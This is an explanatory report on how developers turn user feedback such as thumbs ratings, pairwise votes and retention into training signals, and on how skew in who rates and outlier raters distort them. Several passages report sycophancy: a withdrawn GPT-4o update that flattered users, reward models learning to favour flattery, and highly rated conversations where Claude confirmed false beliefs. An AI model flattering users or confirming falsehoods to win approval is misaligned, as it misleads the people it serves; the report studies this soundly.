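# Demographic skew and outlier effects in user feedback used to steer AI systems

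## How does user feedback change an AI system?

User feedback is any signal from a system's users that its developer treats as a judgement of the system's output, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer or a return visit the next day. Developers use these signals to adjust large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They then release the adjusted model to all users, including those who never rated anything. In August 2026, 1 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

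The people who rate an AI system may differ in age, country or politics from the people it serves, and a handful of them may supply much of the feedback. How much either problem matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings, which varies with the kind of feedback.

### Kinds of feedback

| Signal | What the user does | What the developer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Clicks a button under one answer | A yes or no about that answer |
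| Emoji reaction | Attaches a heart, say, to a message | The same, with a more emotional flavour |
| Pairwise vote | Picks one of two answers to the same prompt | Which answer won |
| Written complaint | Types what went wrong, or flags a factual error | Text that a person or a model has to interpret |
| Next message | Continues, rephrases, objects | A guess at satisfaction |
| Retention | Returns the next day, week or month | A return, tied to no particular answer |

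Feedback is explicit when the user gives it on purpose and implicit when the developer infers it from behaviour. Search engines and recommender systems have long relied on implicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes it as an important, perhaps the most important, signal for training ranking models. Chatbot developers have explored it much less, partly because people seldom click the links in a chatbot's answer and the meaning of a click is unclear.

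Companies track different user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, measures whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025).

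These signals are only loosely related. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta AI users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in their second week. After controlling for factors such as the number of prompts, a thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down share ten points higher with 7% lower odds. These correlations are small and may not be causal, since someone who arrives enthusiastic may both give more thumbs-up ratings and stay longer.

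### From one click to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit, gets a wrong answer and clicks thumbs-down. OpenAI has published the first and last steps of what can happen next, and Meta has published the steps in between. The sequence below combines the two accounts, so it may not match exactly what happened to any single click.

When a user clicks a feedback button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for its commercial products, in which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Removing the link protects the user, but it probably also makes skew harder to measure,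 because without another identifier nobody can later count how many clicks came from one person or find out which group that person belonged to.

Next the developer decides which conversations to keep. Meta's team first filtered for privacy and safety, then removed near-duplicate prompts, then adjusted the sample to meet quotas. At least 10% of the sample had to be first turns of a conversation, and no single character could account for more than 3%. The published list of main quotas also covers region and language, but it has no cap per user and no quota for age or gender.

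The remaining data is then labelled. In Nie and colleagues' scheme, each signal has its own model, and an answer gets a 1 if the signal occurred and a 0 if not. For the thumbs-down model, the wrong answer about the deposit is a 1 and an answer that drew silence is a 0. For the thumbs-up model, both are 0, so the complaint gets the same label as silence. Each of these is a reward model, which predicts how well a response will be rated. It learns to estimate the probability of its signal from the conversation and the answer.

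A reward model trained on thumbs-up clicks predicts whether users will click, which depends only partly on whether they approve. If two groups both like 80% of the answers they get, but one clicks thumbs-up on 5% of the answers it likes and the other on 1%, their recorded approval rates will be 4% and 0.8%. If the model's only input is the conversation, it will tend to give higher scores to topics the first group talks about.

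The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer gives the language model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them according to the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual objective in statistical terms, as expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Without that penalty, the model can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates.

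A single thumbs-down very slightly lowers the score of similar answers, because it is one label among many (Meta's reward model for Love reactions had a million examples). User feedback is also only one of several reward signals. OpenAI, for example, also scores answers for correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules. The developer sets the relative weights of these signals, which shape the result.

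Training on feedback is now one part of post-training, the series of steps that turns a raw text predictor into a product. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the preference stage mostly shapes style and tastes that are hard to quantify, while a separate stage trains the model on problems with checkable answers. Skewed feedback is therefore more likely to affect tone, length and manner than arithmetic.

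The feedback cycle can be quick. Meta's team went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Cursor's model about every five hours.

### Scores from pairwise votes

A thumbs click concerns a single answer. When someone has compared two answers to the same prompt, developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores:

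P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the vote. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap from votes. If 75 of 100 voters pick A, the gap that fits best is about 1.1.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote shifts the gap between the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that vote. In the example, this value is 0.27 for a vote for A and 0.73 for a vote for B, so the less expected vote has nearly three times the effect.

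Only the gap between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Lambert, and Liu and colleagues, both stress that adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This is useful because anything that raises both scores equally, such as a cheerful rater or a pleasant topic, doesn't affect the comparison.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can mislead a reward model. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed a lot between kinds of use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, or clicked at the end of a chat, when people were saying thank you and good night. For these reasons, the team did not use its user-signal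 models in reinforcement learning.

### Routes that bypass the reward

The team did use two of those models, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to help choose training data through rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best answer becomes a training example if its score clears a threshold. Users' clicks therefore influence which examples the next model imitates, but the developer never rewards the model directly for earning a click.

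Written complaints can also be used to train a model without a reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each token of its original answer with and without the objection in its context. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens that the objection made less likely. Developers can also use complaints to test a model. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI counted 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims from GPT‑5.5 Instant than from its predecessor.

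Developers also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current model or a candidate and compare what the users do. Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic and read the results after a week, using two measures. "Breadth" was the share of periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. "Depth" was the average total engagement among users who had any. A user's share of periods can't exceed 1, but the formula for depth has no upper limit, so a very heavy user can move depth much further.

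A live test can contradict a reward model's ratings. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the answers of Meta's twelfth version higher 70.7% of the time, but in the live test breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell 2.9%.

Random assignment makes the two groups of users in an A/B test comparable, but it doesn't change who clicks the feedback buttons. If the developer judges the test on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the result reflects only the minority in each group who give them. Retention covers everyone in the test, but users may keep returning to a model that serves them badly. The GPT‑4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew for flattering people, had won its A/B test because users came back more often, The Decoder reported. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, likens A/B testing to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, since developers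 keep only the updates that raise the metric. The post also says that one bit per update is weak pressure and probably had not shaped models much so far.

Finally, feedback can change what a company offers. After OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o during the launch of GPT‑5, some paying users objected that they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move their work over. OpenAI brought the model back and says this feedback directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. Because that figure dates from after the improvements, it cannot show how many users shared the original complaints. A company acting on complaints alone would not know that number either.

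### Users and paid annotators

Much of what researchers know about human feedback comes from professional raters rather than users. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A developer hires a data vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks. The developer can select and replace these raters, whereas users decide for themselves whether to give feedback, follow no instructions, and rate their own conversations.

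An annotator's employer can also check the work. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of answer pairs. When tested against one randomly chosen annotator, a trained reward model looked hardly more accurate than an untrained one (about 60% against 59%). The difference was clear on pairs where all three annotators agreed (71% against 67%). An ordinary thumbs-down has no second judgment to check it against. Meta's team made annotators' preferences its main reward, partly because user signals were so noisy. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, drew the opposite conclusion because annotators follow priorities that researchers have defined, which everyday users may not share.

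Evidence about annotators does not automatically apply to users. If paid raters of different ages judge the same answers differently, that is evidence about their opinions, but it doesn't show whether users of those ages would rate answers at all or ask the same questions. The owner of an Anthropic Team or Enterprise plan can also switch off rating for the whole organisation, so some groups cannot rate answers. Studies of "users" may also draw on paid workers. The implicit-feedback data in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* consist of 1,336 interactions by 59 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

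### Target population, skew and outliers

The target population is the people whose views the feedback is supposed to represent. Demographic skew is a difference in demographic make-up between the feedback and the target population. An outlier is a rating or a rater far from the rest in opinion, volume or both. Outliers are not necessarily mistakes. For example, the one lawyer among a thousand raters may be the only person to notice that the answer about the deposit was wrong.

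Either can occur without the other. Let the target population be half under 30 and half older, and let the developer hold 100 ratings:

- **Skew, no outlier:** 90 people under 30 and 10 older people give one rating each, and all the ratings are close together.
- **Outlier, no skew:** each age group supplies 50 ratings, but 40 of the younger group's 50 come from one person.

Comparing age shares would reveal the problem in the first dataset but not the second, while counting ratings per person would reveal only the problem in the second. Skew also depends on whom the developer means to serve, which can't be determined from the data. Ratings that match the age mix of a chatbot's current users may still be badly skewed if the developer means to serve every adult in the country.

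## Which users give feedback, and about which conversations?

A rating reaches a developer only if someone has access to the product, uses it, lets the company keep the data, notices the feedback button and decides to click it. People drop out at every step. If one group drops out at a higher rate than another, the feedback becomes skewed, even though nobody meant to exclude anyone.

Modest differences multiply. Take an invented example with two groups of equal size:

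| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use the product | 600 | 400 |
| Notice the button | 480 | 240 |
| Click it | 48 | 12 |

People in group A are 1.5 times as likely as people in group B to use the product. Those who use it are 1.33 times as likely to notice the button, and those who notice it are twice as likely to click. Group A therefore supplies four times as many raters as group B, or 80% of the total. These differences can also cancel out. If 10% of the people in group B who noticed the button clicked it, compared with 5% in group A, each group would supply 24 raters, and a developer comparing the totals would see no skew. Those 24 could still be unusual members of their group, which the developer couldn't tell from the totals.

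### Access and use

The most detailed public figures on chatbot users come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed consumer accounts from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. By then about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, roughly 10% of the world's adults. If the target population is every adult, about nine in ten were missing before any user chose whether to give feedback.

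The mix of users has changed a lot. The team inferred gender from first names, excluding names not clearly associated with one gender. About 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first few months, compared with 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, describes adoption as resembling the general adult population. That is fair for gender but not for age, because people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages, although the age gap had narrowed somewhat. Usage was also growing faster in low- and middle-income countries. ChatGPT has since reached a billion weekly users, so these proportions have probably changed again.

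For feedback, a group's share of messages matters more than its share of users, because every answer is another chance to give feedback. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up earlier have consistently sent more messages each, and the early users were mostly men. Men may therefore still send more than half of the messages, even though they are no longer a majority of users.

There is less evidence on education. The team obtained job and education data for about 130,000 users from public sources, and found that educated users and those in highly paid professions were substantially more likely to use ChatGPT for work. This doesn't show how many people without a degree use ChatGPT at all, and people whose careers are publicly documented may differ from other users.

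The choice of product also affects which conversations can receive feedback. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier Anthropic analysis, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Those percentages have different denominators, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also found a large share of programming on Claude. They classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and about 40% concerned software development. Claude's conversations are thus much more technical than ChatGPT's even before users decide which ones to give feedback on.

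### Permission to use the data

Chatterji and colleagues studied what people ask ChatGPT, but their message samples left out users who had told OpenAI not to train on their conversations. The samples also left out users under 18, people who weren't logged in, banned accounts and deleted conversations.

Excluding users who opt out skews the data toward groups that opt out less often. Lawyers and doctors might opt out more often than students, for instance, but that is a guess, and a study that excludes opted-out users can't test it. Testing it would require a separate opt-out rate for each group, not just an overall rate.

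Opting out at OpenAI removes a user from the implicit feedback but not always from the explicit feedback, because clicking a feedback button can override the opt-out. The company may therefore learn only from the conversations that user cared enough to rate.

Research datasets are also limited to conversations that people agreed to share. WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with GPT models, came from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Anyone unwilling to accept those terms is missing from the dataset and from the studies that rely on it.

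### Noticing the button

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. Other products had a feedback button that was hidden by default. Some websites showed it only when the user hovered over the answer, and some apps required the user to press and hold the answer or open a menu.

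The mobile and web versions of the same product often had different feedback options. Some products let users send both praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on a phone, and some had no feedback option on the phone at all. People who mainly use a phone would then be under-represented in the ratings or look unusually dissatisfied. Phone-only use probably varies with income and country, so these differences would probably skew the feedback demographically, but the team inspected interfaces and did not measure who used which version.

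People who notice a feedback button may still misunderstand what it is for. Frik and colleagues also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. All of them noticed thumbs icons below an answer, but some missed icons laid over an image. Some of those asked to report a harmful answer or a technical fault passed over the thumbs and looked for a "report" link or customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs were just for voting. The most serious complaints may therefore be the least likely to appear in the thumbs data. With only 13 participants, all aged 36 to 70, the study can't show how often this happens.

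A survey gives a rough idea of how many people drop out here. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, questioned 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, 78 explained why:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
| Lacked the time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so saw no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
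| Dissatisfied, but doubted feedback would help | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

Thirty-four of the 78 (44%) either hadn't noticed the option or didn't know how to use it. A developer who took silence as satisfaction would have been right about 17 of the 78. The group is small and the survey dates from ChatGPT's first six months, so the exact shares matter less than the variety of reasons for staying silent.

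### Choosing to click

The clearest measurement of how rarely users give feedback comes from Google. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from spring 2025 for a sample of 372 developers using Cider Chat, the company's internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of roughly 6,300 conversations (2%).

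Because each conversation belongs to one developer, these numbers mean that at most about 120 of the 372 developers rated anything in the nine weeks, and at least two-thirds never did. The ratings were also clustered within conversations. If they had been spread randomly across turns, nearly all 200 would have been in different conversations.

For this sample, Nam and colleagues considered only developers who had made more than ten requests, a threshold based on the median, which excluded roughly half of the tool's 10,000 or so users. They wanted to avoid counting people who were just testing it with a greeting. But the excluded half presumably also includes people who tried the assistant, disliked it and stopped, and the study doesn't show how often they clicked.

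As an alternative to the thumbs, the team had a language model judge the tone of each message a developer sent after an answer, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which gave a signal more than 13 times as often as the thumbs did. When two of the authors labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time. The team could compare tone with the thumbs for only 32 turns. The two signals were clearly related in those turns, but that is a small sample for treating one as a substitute for the other.

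Analysing users' messages includes people who never click a feedback button, but it misses developers who ask one question and leave, because they write no second message to analyse. About a third of the conversations were like that. Developers who stopped using the tool had also tended to write more negative messages beforehand, so the most dissatisfied users may be the first to stop providing feedback, although the correlation between tone and returning was weak (0.15).

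Feedback rates in other products are mostly low too. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), whose own experiments are simulations, cites rates of 0.5% to 5% in deployed systems. Meta AI's Love reactions are rarer, at about 0.1%. For feedback that people type into the chat, *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 38,992 among 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or just under 4%.

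That last figure depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read a small set of conversations by hand and counted any follow-up that rephrased the request, corrected the answer or asked for something missing. By this definition, the second message contained feedback in 30 of their 34 WildChat conversations. The language model they tried as an automatic detector found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, so automated counts may be too low. Users rarely judge an answer outright, but those who continue the conversation often indicate that it fell short.

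### Who clicks, and why

Logs like Google's show how often people click, but Cooper and Zafiroglu relied on their survey to learn who those people are. They recruited on social media, on forums for AI developers and enthusiasts, and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, where they screened for people who had given feedback. As a result, 84% of the respondents had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features and 76% had used the thumbs, so these percentages can't be generalized to all users.

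Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men. Over half lived in continental Europe, with 4.5% in North America and 1.8% in Asia. They were also unusually familiar with the technology: 27% had formal training in AI, machine learning or data science, and 21% worked or had worked in a related field. Some of this reflects the forums where the survey was advertised and how early it ran. In other surveys that spring, only about 15% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT.

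Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, but region was moderately associated with writing comments. Otherwise, demographic groups gave much the same kinds of feedback. This suggests that familiarity with AI may matter more than age or gender once someone is using the product. But the survey included few people who had given no feedback, so it could easily have missed a demographic difference in who gives feedback at all.

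Among respondents who used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% of conversations rated at Google, even allowing for a different product and a sample selected for giving feedback. A few people may really rate half of their conversations, in which case they would supply a large part of the data, or people may remember clicking more often than they do. A company could use its logs to distinguish between these explanations, which a survey can't do.

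The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu gave one point to each motive a person ticked and two to the main one. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159, while expressing social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute the low score partly to the design of the interface. Frik and colleagues' inspection supports that explanation. They found that complaint menus always covered topics like accuracy and tone but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, so a lack of complaints about bias is weak evidence that users saw none.

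Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in 2024 that the characteristics of ChatGPT's users, and of those who gave feedback, were not freely available. OpenAI's usage study has since provided much of the missing information about users in general. Learning who gives feedback would take a similar breakdown of those users by age, gender, country and education, drawn from a company's own records. A survey that sought out people who give feedback can't replace that breakdown.

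### Selection by moment

A user who rates 2 out of 100 conversations chooses which 2 to rate. This selection can distort feedback even if every user rates the same number of conversations.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. If users rate 1% of the satisfying answers and 5% of the others, the developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Recorded approval is 44%, although 80% of the answers satisfied the user. A fivefold difference in response rates is plausible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites response rates in deployed systems that differ between topics by factors of 10 to 30.

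In Meta's character chats, when users clicked affected what the reward models learned. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to early clarifying questions, so the thumbs models came to favour long answers over asking what the user meant. Clicks during goodbyes led them to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues also report that their models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, so a poor answer late in a happy chat could score well.

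Selection can also skew the data after users give feedback, when developers choose which prompts to train on. Nie and colleagues wanted to train on difficult prompts, which developers usually find by looking for low average scores from the reward model. But their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so this method would have over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold. The team instead picked prompts where the scores of several candidate answers varied most.

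Liu and colleagues found that typed feedback became more common later in a conversation and was mostly negative. Praise was rare, and it was a doubtful guide to quality. The researchers compared prompts that had led to praise with randomly chosen ones in two datasets, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a site where people test chatbots against each other. In both datasets, the praised exchanges began with slightly more toxic prompts. When the researchers read these exchanges, they found users praising the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, some users were using praise to coax the model into harmful tasks. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were also the clearest and most demanding on average.

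Demographic groups can also give different ratings because they use AI for different tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT users gave better ratings when they asked for information or advice than when they asked for a piece of work, such as a draft email. Requests for a piece of work made up 56% of work-related messages but 40% of messages overall. Educated users, who use ChatGPT more for work, could therefore seem harder to please even if everyone judged the same answer identically. A developer would need to compare ratings within the same kind of task to tell whether the groups judge answers differently.

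### What Claude's raters approve of

Anthropic's study of Claude shows what this selection can mean for a developer who treats approval as a goal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user will come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or act against their own values. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them, and a user having Claude write every message to a romantic partner.

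The team sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that users who give ratings are a self-selected group and that problematic conversations may be over-represented. In this sample, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of risk and across subject areas, so differences in topic don't explain it.

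When conversations showed signs that harm had occurred, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or made a judgement against their own values. In many of the latter conversations, users expressed regret. This is probably because people give lower ratings when they notice harm, and someone who has come to believe something false usually hasn't noticed.

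This evidence comes only from people who clicked, and it may not extend to everyone who had such a conversation. Users who wanted their suspicions confirmed may have been more likely to click than those who came away uneasy. Each rating also covers the whole conversation and doesn't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. But a company that trains on thumbs data is training on these raters' approval, regardless of what users who didn't rate thought.

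The mix of rated conversations can also shift over time. The share with disempowerment potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. The study did not identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Another possible explanation is that as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people had less reason to give feedback about them, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. In that case, the feedback would show a growing problem even if Claude's conversations as a whole had stayed the same.

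## Do demographic groups rate the same answers differently?

Skew in who responds distorts a result only if the groups disagree. In the invented example above, group A was half the population but supplied 80% of the raters. If 70% of each group likes an answer, the developer records 70% approval, whatever the mix of raters. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B like it, true approval is still 70%, but the developer records 76%. The 6-point error is group A's excess share of raters (30 points) multiplied by the gap in approval between the groups (20 points).

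Studies of rating gaps between demographic groups seem to contradict each other. Some find that young and old people, or men and women, judge AI systems quite differently, while others find that knowing a rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education hardly helps predict that person's ratings. Nearly all of this evidence comes from recruited raters, whose opinions may differ from those of users who give feedback unprompted.

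### Rankings of whole models

The biggest of these studies is HUMAINE, run by staff of Prolific, a company with a commercial interest in showing that who is sampled matters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, sampled by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then picked an overall winner or a tie. The team fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and adjusts each AI model's score for each group.

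Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people than with younger people.

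Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move one several places. Splitting the data by group also leaves few comparisons per model, only about 130 to 190 in each of the 22 demographic samples if they were spread evenly. When *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed a later version of the data by group, it kept only 15 of 33 models so that each group had enough connected comparisons. Still, noise alone doesn't easily explain why age stood out, since the ethnic and political groups were generally smaller than the age groups.

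The choice of topic is a bigger problem, because people who asked about different topics rated different answers. If Magistral Medium were good at the topics younger people brought up, it would rank higher among them even if younger and older people had the same tastes.

Earlier evidence from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, suggests that topic matters a good deal. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In 39% of the conversations participants could raise any subject, and in the rest they were asked to talk about their values or a controversial issue.

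People's backgrounds influenced what they asked. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and women and non-binary people talked more than men about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. The topic in turn affected how the models ranked. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

PRISM's rankings also differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral's 7B model rose seven in Africa. But the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people. The US and UK each supplied at least 300 participants, leaving an average of at most 180 in each of the other five regions, so a move of seven places probably reflects some chance variation as well as a real difference. HUMAINE has about fifteen times as many participants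 and gives steadier estimates, but it covers only two countries, so PRISM remains useful for comparing regions despite its age.

Kirk and colleagues also tested who loses when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. When all 100 were men, the population as a whole tended to do worse than when the 100 were representative. When all 100 were white, non-white people were worse off even though the population's average rating was slightly higher.

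### Ratings of identical answers

Researchers have to show every group the same answers to separate differences in preference from differences in topic. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,095 people in the US and Germany in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. The participants rated answers from a shared set of 1,761 prompts and answers about gender, which was translated for the Germans. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, using a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

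The team reports percentage differences from a statistical model for ordered ratings. These are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, which sound larger than the corresponding changes in the share of votes. The last column below converts them to changes in that share, assuming that half of the comparison group would rate an answer above a given point on the scale.

| Quality | Groups compared | Reported difference | Share of first group above that point |
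|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 18% lower | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 40.6% lower | 37% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black with white participants | 58% higher | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 27% higher | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black with white participants | 44% higher | 59% |

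Most of the gaps are therefore around 5 to 13 percentage points. Some prompts came from collections designed to elicit harmful answers, and the model that answered them had no safety filtering, so gaps on ordinary requests may well be smaller.

Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

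*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence on a narrower question. In the study, 1,000 paid raters read pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. Each rater judged 20 pairs, drawn from the 1,500 on which earlier raters had disagreed most.

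Acceptance of unequal treatment varied with education, politics and age. The odds of accepting it were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high-school education as for graduates, so if half of graduates accepted it, 44% of the high-school group would. The odds ratio was 0.81 for political independents compared with Democrats, and 0.85 for people aged 38 and over compared with younger people, though the paper's text and table disagree on the direction of the age difference. Men and women gave nearly identical answers.

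The paper's abstract also lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the characteristics associated with different fairness preferences. But neither had a statistically significant effect on the raters' own opinions, and both mattered only when raters guessed what the average American would say. A developer who asks raters to judge on behalf of a general audience could therefore introduce a group difference that doesn't appear when raters give their own opinions.

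Ali and colleagues' newer study extends this work from moderation decisions to chatbot answers and adds a second country. It also shows that differences between groups' ratings can carry over into models trained on them. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.6 points. In each case, the better-scoring model was tuned on ratings from the group that judged the original answers more harshly.

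### How little demographics predict about one person

Even if women find an answer more toxic than men do on average, a particular woman may not. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much group membership improves predictions of individual people's ratings. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly assigned people to groups of the same sizes.

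Real demographic groups worked no better than random ones. For women's ratings, accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100 was 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men's, it was 67.7 and 67.6. But the model also had examples of each person's past ratings, which may capture most of what their demographics would reveal. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether demographics help when a developer knows nothing else about a rater.

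In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus a unique ID for the rater.

Demographics slightly improved the model's predictions for raters it had seen in training, but a rater's ID number improved them much more. For new raters, demographics added almost nothing. The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so the model could use their profile as an ID. It learned those individuals' habits, which were little help in predicting how other people of the same age, gender, race and education would rate.

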